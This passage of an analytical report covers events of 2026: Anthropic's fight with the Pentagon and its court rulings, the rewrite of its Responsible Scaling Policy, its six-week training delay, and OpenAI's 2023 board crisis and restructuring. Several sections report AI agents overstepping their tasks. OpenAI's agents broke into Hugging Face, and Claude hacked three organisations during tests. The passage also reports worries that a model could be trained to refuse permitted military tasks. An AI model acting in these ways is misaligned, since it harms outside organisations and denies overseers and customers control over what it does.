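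At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only the use of Claude in direct work on the department's contracts, so contractors could still use Claude for other work. That same morning, a day after Hegseth had formally declared the company a national security risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

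Anthropic told the court that the measures, applied in full, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That is at least ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers had expressed doubts to the company about working with it, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The government's power over Anthropic therefore came mostly from its influence on other customers rather than its own spending.

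### Two courts and two statutes

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief.

| Measure | Effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Federal agencies stop using Claude | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Hegseth's instruction to contractors | No business of any kind with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
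| Designation under a defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Excludes Anthropic from national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Keeps Claude out of the department's systems and contract work | An appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin suspended the measures in her case on 26 March and issued a final ruling against most of them in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Much of her evidence came from the government. The only document justifying the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, which partly attributed the growing risk to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo also warned of hidden "backdoors", but the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could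 access a model after deployment. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Lin concluded that the company could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if officials had let it respond. She did not question the department's right to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the military. In April it declined to suspend the other designation because it was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The department reviewed and upheld its decision in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote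 that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (Associated Press, 2026, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerned a supplier's conduct rather than its motives.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

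The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery, while the majority in Washington worried about how the company might train a model before delivery. That worry has some basis, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. But the department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it, and should notice if it refuses ordinary military tasks. The majority's reading could also apply to every AI supplier, since any of them could train its next model to refuse certain requests.

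On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

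The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than five weeks after its own deadline. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Claude ran inside Maven, the department's main platform for organising intelligence, and was hard to remove quickly.

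### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI and xAI agreed to the Pentagon's demands, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Canadian Lawyer. The Pentagon also signed a contract with Google. OpenAI announced its deal on the day Trump banned Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. On 5 March, he apologised for the memo's tone and said its assessment was out of date.

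His criticism may have been hasty. A filter run by the developer can block a request, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do. But a developer that has agreed to all lawful uses has little ground for defending a filter that blocks one. How much protection OpenAI's arrangement gives therefore depends on who can change the filter.

Some employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. They did so in a personal capacity, even as their employers did business with the Pentagon.

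### Military-use policies before and after the election

Two of the three best-known cases of AI developers loosening their policies on military use came before Trump won the 2024 election, which suggests that his return wasn't what made developers more willing to work with the military.

| Company | Date | What changed | Election, 5 November 2024 | Inauguration, 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
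| OpenAI | 10 January 2024 | Removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on developing weapons | 300 days before | 376 days before |
| Meta | 4 November 2024 | Opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and contractors, as an exception to its ban on military use | 1 day before | 77 days before |
| Google | 4 February 2025 | Dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | 91 days after | 15 days after |

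OpenAI acted under Biden, before the first Republican primary, so Trump's victory can't explain its decision. The company said it wanted to allow national security work such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency. Meta made its announcement before the election result was known. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers with military links had used Llama, which made an American exception easier to defend. But Meta had probably begun talking to its partners before that report.

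Only Google's change fits the political explanation. The company made its pledge in 2018 after staff protested its work on Project Maven, the forerunner of the platform in which the military later ran Claude. When Google dropped the pledge, two of its executives cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The new president may have affected the timing, since a company that had expected criticism from Washington could now expect approval. But two of Google's rivals had already made similar changes before the election.

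### Whether the change of government caused the dispute

Trump's arrival alone did not start the dispute with Anthropic. The two limits were in place when he took office, and his officials accepted them for most of 2025, approving Claude for more sensitive systems and signing the $200 million agreement. Hegseth had run the department since January, so a change of secretary does not explain the demand that autumn either. Plans to use Claude more widely are a better explanation, because restrictions that matter little in a trial become more of a problem when a whole department relies on the model.

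A Democratic defence secretary might well have objected to the same terms. The department's policy under Biden also allowed some autonomous weapons, so a demand for all lawful uses would have covered those weapons.

The severity of the response is easier to attribute to this administration. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling". The administration ordered every agency to stop using Claude and tried to ban private companies from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work, neither of which an ordinary contract dispute would have required. In a leaked memo, Amodei attributed the response to the company's failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation, as well as the two limits. He was not neutral, but Lin's findings support the view that the government was punishing Anthropic for more than its refusal to sign.

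The change of president altered what administration officials could do to Anthropic, but they also disagreed among themselves about whether to do it. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it. In June, however, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's models. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

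### What the pressure changed

Anthropic made its largest known concession before anyone threatened it publicly, when it gave up most of its restrictions on military use during the negotiations over GenAI.mil. At that point the department was still an ordinary customer offering a large order. The later threats put far more money at risk, but Anthropic kept its two remaining limits. It revised its general safety policy in the same week as the deadline, but the two limits were terms of use and did not depend on that policy. Nothing in the litigation suggests that the company tested its models less because of the dispute.

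Under the earlier inequality, a company facing losses of this size would give in unless something else made the limits valuable. Amodei's convictions are one plausible reason Anthropic held out. But he also believed the designation was unlawful and told customers that most of them would be unaffected, so he may have expected the real losses to be much smaller than the threatened ones. Employees and other customers may have valued the limits too. We can't tell from this case how much each of these reasons mattered.

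Rivals could see fairly clearly that a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms can lose its contract, and that competitors will take the work. An official told Axios in February that Anthropic would "pay a price", according to Scientific American, so deterrence was probably part of the aim. Refusing may also harm employees' later careers, if Collin Burns did lose his post at the US testing centre because he had worked for Anthropic. But Lin's ruling limits what the government can do to a company's other business. The continued interest in Mythos also suggests that a developer with a capable enough model can keep some government customers even while one department blacklists it.

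Rivals could also learn that arguing in public is dangerous. Lin found that the private negotiations had stayed respectful, and that the government would plausibly have made a deal quietly after punishing Anthropic in public. A company that wants to keep a limit now has a reason to negotiate in private and say nothing about the result. Outsiders then could not tell which limits it had kept.

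## Anthropic's dropped promise to pause and its later delay

In the same week that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it withdrew its promise to pause, the central promise of its safety policy, citing the political climate as one reason. By late October 2026 it had decided to delay training its next model. Dario Amodei was chief executive and Donald Trump was president throughout, so a change of leader cannot explain why the company loosened its policy and then slowed down.

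### How the policy worked from 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted the safeguards required at each threshold into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the safety levels of American biology laboratories. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), ASL-2 was enough for a model whose advice on biological weapons was unreliable or no more detailed than what an internet search would turn up. ASL-3 was for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such weapons. It required filters to block dangerous answers and better protection of the model's weights.

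Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI.

In its February 2026 post on the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped rivals would copy the policy and that each threshold would produce evidence that could persuade governments to act. The company had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It also expected that some of the later safeguards would be beyond any single developer, and hoped that governments would help to put them in place by the time its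 models needed them.

The policy affected Anthropic's conduct at least twice. In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reports that he delayed the release by almost a week for tests, although rivals were rushing out their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. The team concluded that the model was weaker than it had feared. In May, the company could not rule out the danger for Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3.

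Anthropic was also loosening parts of the policy. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported, when Opus 4 came out, that the company had not fully done so. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in March 2025 to drop this kind of promise. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the Opus 4 release, it also decided that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. None of these changes removed the promise to pause.

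### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the changes mainly concern what it would do about more capable models.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delays promised only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
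| Protecting weights from state hackers | Required at higher levels of ability | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | A written case that the risks are acceptable | Such a case recommended to the industry; Anthropic pursues goals it sets itself |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Not included |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | A new category |
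| Future safety work | Safeguards tied to thresholds | A public roadmap of goals |
| Overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months |

The promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at this level can make such an argument, it promises to delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic makes no promise for a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation it said it was preparing for.

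The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments". One goal is to keep central records of all important AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Another is to find more weaknesses in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme do.

The Risk Reports go further than the documents companies usually publish with a new model. They cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use, and Anthropic must explain in them why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and one designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the argument depends heavily on the risk that rivals would create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors, must also approve it. Anthropic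 must get an independent review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but object that Anthropic will mostly be assessing itself. They suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals, which would have cost it fairly little.

### Competitor clauses at three companies

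Anthropic had never promised to pause regardless of what other developers did. All three leading developers have written exceptions into their safety frameworks that apply when rivals are careless.

| Framework | Date | What a rival has to do | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Create an "extreme emergency", for example by recklessly bringing on a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions |
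| Anthropic, version 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of its own |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements |

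Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reads OpenAI's clause as permission to cut corners once somebody else has. But OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce any change to its requirements, and check that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 clause also set conditions, since the company would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

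Google's wording is the closest to what Anthropic adopted a year later. Google recommended some protections for the industry as a whole, because they would do little good if only one company applied them. It published this wording on the day it dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, two weeks after Trump's inauguration. OpenAI's clause followed in April. Anthropic had already broadened its own clause three weeks before the 2024 election, while Biden was president, which does not fit a political explanation, although the dates of Google's and OpenAI's clauses would.

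### Political climate and competition

Anthropic's post gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, the company's tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did little to persuade governments. Second, the safeguards it had in mind for later models were very hard for one company to provide. Third, Anthropic cited "an anti-regulatory political climate", writing that "the policy environment has shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level.

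In the policy document, Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this had not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME he had not felt "that it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

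The two causes are connected through the earlier inequality, in which a company tests its models partly to prevent a law. Anthropic wanted a law, because it would apply to its rivals too, so for Anthropic *pL* is a gain it hoped to bring about rather than a loss it hoped to avoid. A government opposed to regulation makes *p* smaller in either case, and this reduced the chance that Anthropic's promise would lead to a law. Competition makes *c* much higher for a pause than for a testing programme, because a company that pauses could lose its place among the leaders.

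Competition was probably the more important cause. The broader clause of October 2024 shows that Anthropic was already worried about careless rivals before Trump won. Another obstacle was technical. According to a report by the think tank RAND that Anthropic cites, protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from government security agencies. A president who favoured regulation would not have removed this obstacle. He might have made Anthropic more willing to wait for a law that applied to everyone, but Congress had not passed one under Biden either.

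The Pentagon's deadline fell in the same week as the rewrite but cannot have prompted it, because the man who led the work had already been pushing for it for about a year.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

That man was Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal defence of the change, Karnofsky (2026) plays down the role of politics. He writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news and that the main reason for the rewrite was to fix design flaws.

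Karnofsky considered the promise's worst flaw to be its effect on the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Staff therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think anyone made an unreasonable decision.

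He also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and after paying for a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He argues that if it had stopped work without such evidence, people would probably have thought it was crying wolf, and that some rivals would have treated the pause as an opportunity.

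The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts much of this but still accuses the company of breaking its word. He argues that people relied on the promise, that a company that breaks one should face consequences even if it had good reason to, and that doing so makes trust between AI companies and governments harder. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to act on it. But he rejects the argument that the old exception already covered the change. That exception was for cases where a reckless rival had reached a threshold first and Anthropic would add only a little to the danger, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to reach the threshold first.

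Mowshowitz is right about the text. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if others did not match them, and now starts from weaker ones, which it strengthens if others do or if it has a clear lead. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for this. The impression probably helped the company too. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for.

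It is less clear that the change made Anthropic's conduct less cautious. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause, and Karnofsky does not believe such a policy would make any frontier developer pause for long on its own. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If his own account is accurate, Anthropic was delaying a release when it withdrew its promise to do so.

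### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei had not become less worried about AI before the rewrite. In a January 2026 essay he complained that concern about AI went in and out of fashion, and wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree so slow that it takes a day to say hello. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also pledged around then to slow down only if every rival did the same.

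On 12 September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down*, 2026). His second was that in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, which was not part of their task. He thought that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving like this could take lasting control of large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

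He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, promising the evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). By December it was working with such evaluators, but Mowshowitz judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving them the full access it had promised, partly because both had trade secrets to protect.

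### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the two main purposes were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

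Alongside the delay, dozens of Anthropic engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic was training sensitive models on isolated computers. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained one for research on its successors (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), though smaller-scale research continued.

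The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled the delay's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in this model the delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its research, so its staff could keep finding better methods for the run that starts in January. The project estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it while progress accelerated, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

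These estimates are a fair test of whether the delay slows AI down, but Amodei mainly wanted to make the next model safer. Six weeks of work by more than a hundred people could improve that model's security even if the delay barely changed when dangerous abilities arrived.

Tech Trenches raises a more basic objection, that only Anthropic knows when the training should have started and will decide when its safety work is good enough to begin. The products that earn money arrived on time, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. The share price rose by 15.9% on the day Anthropic announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not panic, although some of the demand came from index funds that had to buy the shares that day.

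The best evidence that the delay was real comes from the same critic. Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October filing for a stock market listing that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. It listed the delay among the risks to its business, alongside a warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in the filing could have had legal consequences, and a company looking for praise would have announced the delay more prominently.

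### What had changed since February

The filing date shows that Anthropic decided on the delay before the Democrats won Congress on 3 November, so the result could have influenced the decision only if the company expected it. Anthropic was not following the president either. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the September proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House had begun to turn toward oversight by then, but it had not asked anyone to slow down.

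METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. In its listing documents, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already had. The old policy had a very similar threshold, and by Karnofsky's account the company would have had to pause or slow down on reaching it. Anthropic gave up the promise about eight months before it would probably have applied. The old rule might have stopped Anthropic's work for years, while the delay the company chose instead was for at least six weeks.

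The delay also followed a summer of incidents. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. Its staff found the hacks by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta and Google reported similar cases in August and September (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). These incidents are compatible with Amodei's statement that no incident caused the delay, because he was denying a specific trigger in the autumn and had cited Hugging Face in September as a reason to slow down.

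Employees were also pressing for action. In July, 1,224 people at frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI research if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Researchers with links to Anthropic resigned publicly before Amodei's September essay.

Finally, competition had become a weaker reason for Anthropic to keep going. In February it had assumed that its rivals would continue if it stopped. On the day of the September essay, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI, and Elon Musk said that Amodei was right (Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026)). OpenAI had also paused a major training run for a few weeks. A short delay now set Anthropic back less against its rivals than it would have in February,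 and the company raised $81 billion from its listing during the delay.

Faster progress and the summer's incidents are the most likely reasons for the delay, and rivals' behaviour probably made it feasible. The delay is also more consistent with dropping the promise than it appears, because Kaplan had objected to unilateral commitments, and the delay was unilateral but not a commitment. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, as written in February, would not clearly have required it, because Amodei described the company as lacking a safe lead. He chose the delay and said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. A successor who disagreed with him could skip the next one without changing the policy.

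## OpenAI's changes of leadership, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI is the best test of whether company leadership matters. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left, and most of the company's senior safety staff have since changed. Altman has been in charge for all but a few days of this period, so OpenAI's record also indicates how much a company's conduct can vary under one chief executive.

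### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its main duty to humanity rather than to investors. In its investment terms, OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had reportedly committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

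A majority of the directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without asking the company's investors. In November 2023 the board had six members, having not replaced three directors who left earlier that year, so four votes were enough. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur.

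### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

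On Saturday investors began pressing for Altman's return. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from "malfeasance" or anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. The directors themselves explained very little.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Late that night the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Two months earlier Shear had publicly supported slowing AI development sharply.

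By Monday morning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever signed the letter too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

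Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former joint chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Altman did not immediately get his board seat back, and he accepted an outside investigation. Microsoft gained a non-voting seat.

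### What the dispute was about

Later explanations of Altman's dismissal differ on how much safety concerns contributed to it. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board. In its summary of the findings, published in March 2024, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI added that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

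Toner gave a different emphasis in a podcast that May, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Fortune (2024) reported that before the dismissal Altman had also berated her for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised OpenAI. In 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that he had written a long memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

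These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The directors complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, and a board in that position also cannot check whether the company is testing its models properly. None of the accounts describes the directors trying to stop a particular model. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation, so outsiders cannot weigh WilmerHale's evidence against Toner's.

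### Where power lay

No court overturned Altman's dismissal, and the board seems to have had the legal power to fire him. The board lost because Microsoft and the employees could take the company's work elsewhere. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a licence to its technology and could offer the staff jobs. The employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without Altman. Many also distrusted directors who would not explain themselves.

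A board that wants to restrain a company for the sake of safety therefore needs the support of its employees or a reason they will accept, and OpenAI's directors had neither. Shear, who was in charge for roughly three days, was the closest OpenAI came to having a chief executive who already favoured much slower AI development, but his tenure was too short to affect any model.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

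In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI created a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The promise did not cover computing power acquired later, so if the company's supply grew tenfold, the team's allocation would amount to only 2% of the new total.

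OpenAI does not appear to have published how much the team received. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI dissolved the team that same month, ten months into the four years. Until then, the company could have said that most of the promised share was still to come, because the promise did not set yearly amounts.

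Sutskever and Leike had both just resigned. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes a post in which Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that this had happened "over the past years". He added that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

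Others left more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) and only about 16 remained by August. He described "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. Kokotajlo was a critic who no longer worked there, so his count is approximate. The co-founder John Schulman left for Anthropic that month, and three more senior leaders, including Murati, announced their departures in September, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. Leike had also gone to Anthropic, so the industry kept some of the expertise that OpenAI lost.

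The failed dismissal probably contributed to the team's end. Sutskever was its most senior advocate, and after November he lost his board seat and largely stopped coming to the office. But the "past years" Leike referred to began well before the crisis, and so did the commercial success of ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI a profitable use for every chip. In 2024 the company was also hiring a chief financial officer and a chief product officer. The crisis removed people who might have resisted the commercial pressure that already existed.

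### The 2025 restructuring

The company's legal structure changed more slowly. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The change removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, so Altman's position still formally depends on it. At the time, however, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board.

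The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI had created the committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike's resignation. Altman was one of its first members but left it that September. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, the committee belongs to the foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

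This power is easier to use than the one the board tried to use in 2023, because the committee can stop one model without dismissing anyone or threatening the whole company. A new chief executive also could not simply cancel terms that two state governments had negotiated. But the committee's members are part-time directors who, like the old board, depend on executives and staff for information.

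Little is publicly known about the committee's work. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's longer account in August of why it had halted some training does not mention the committee. The attorneys general had written about stopping releases, but much of the danger that summer came from unreleased models. The committee's power to require other measures might cover those models, but it is not known to have used either power against the executives' wishes.

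### Safety moves into research

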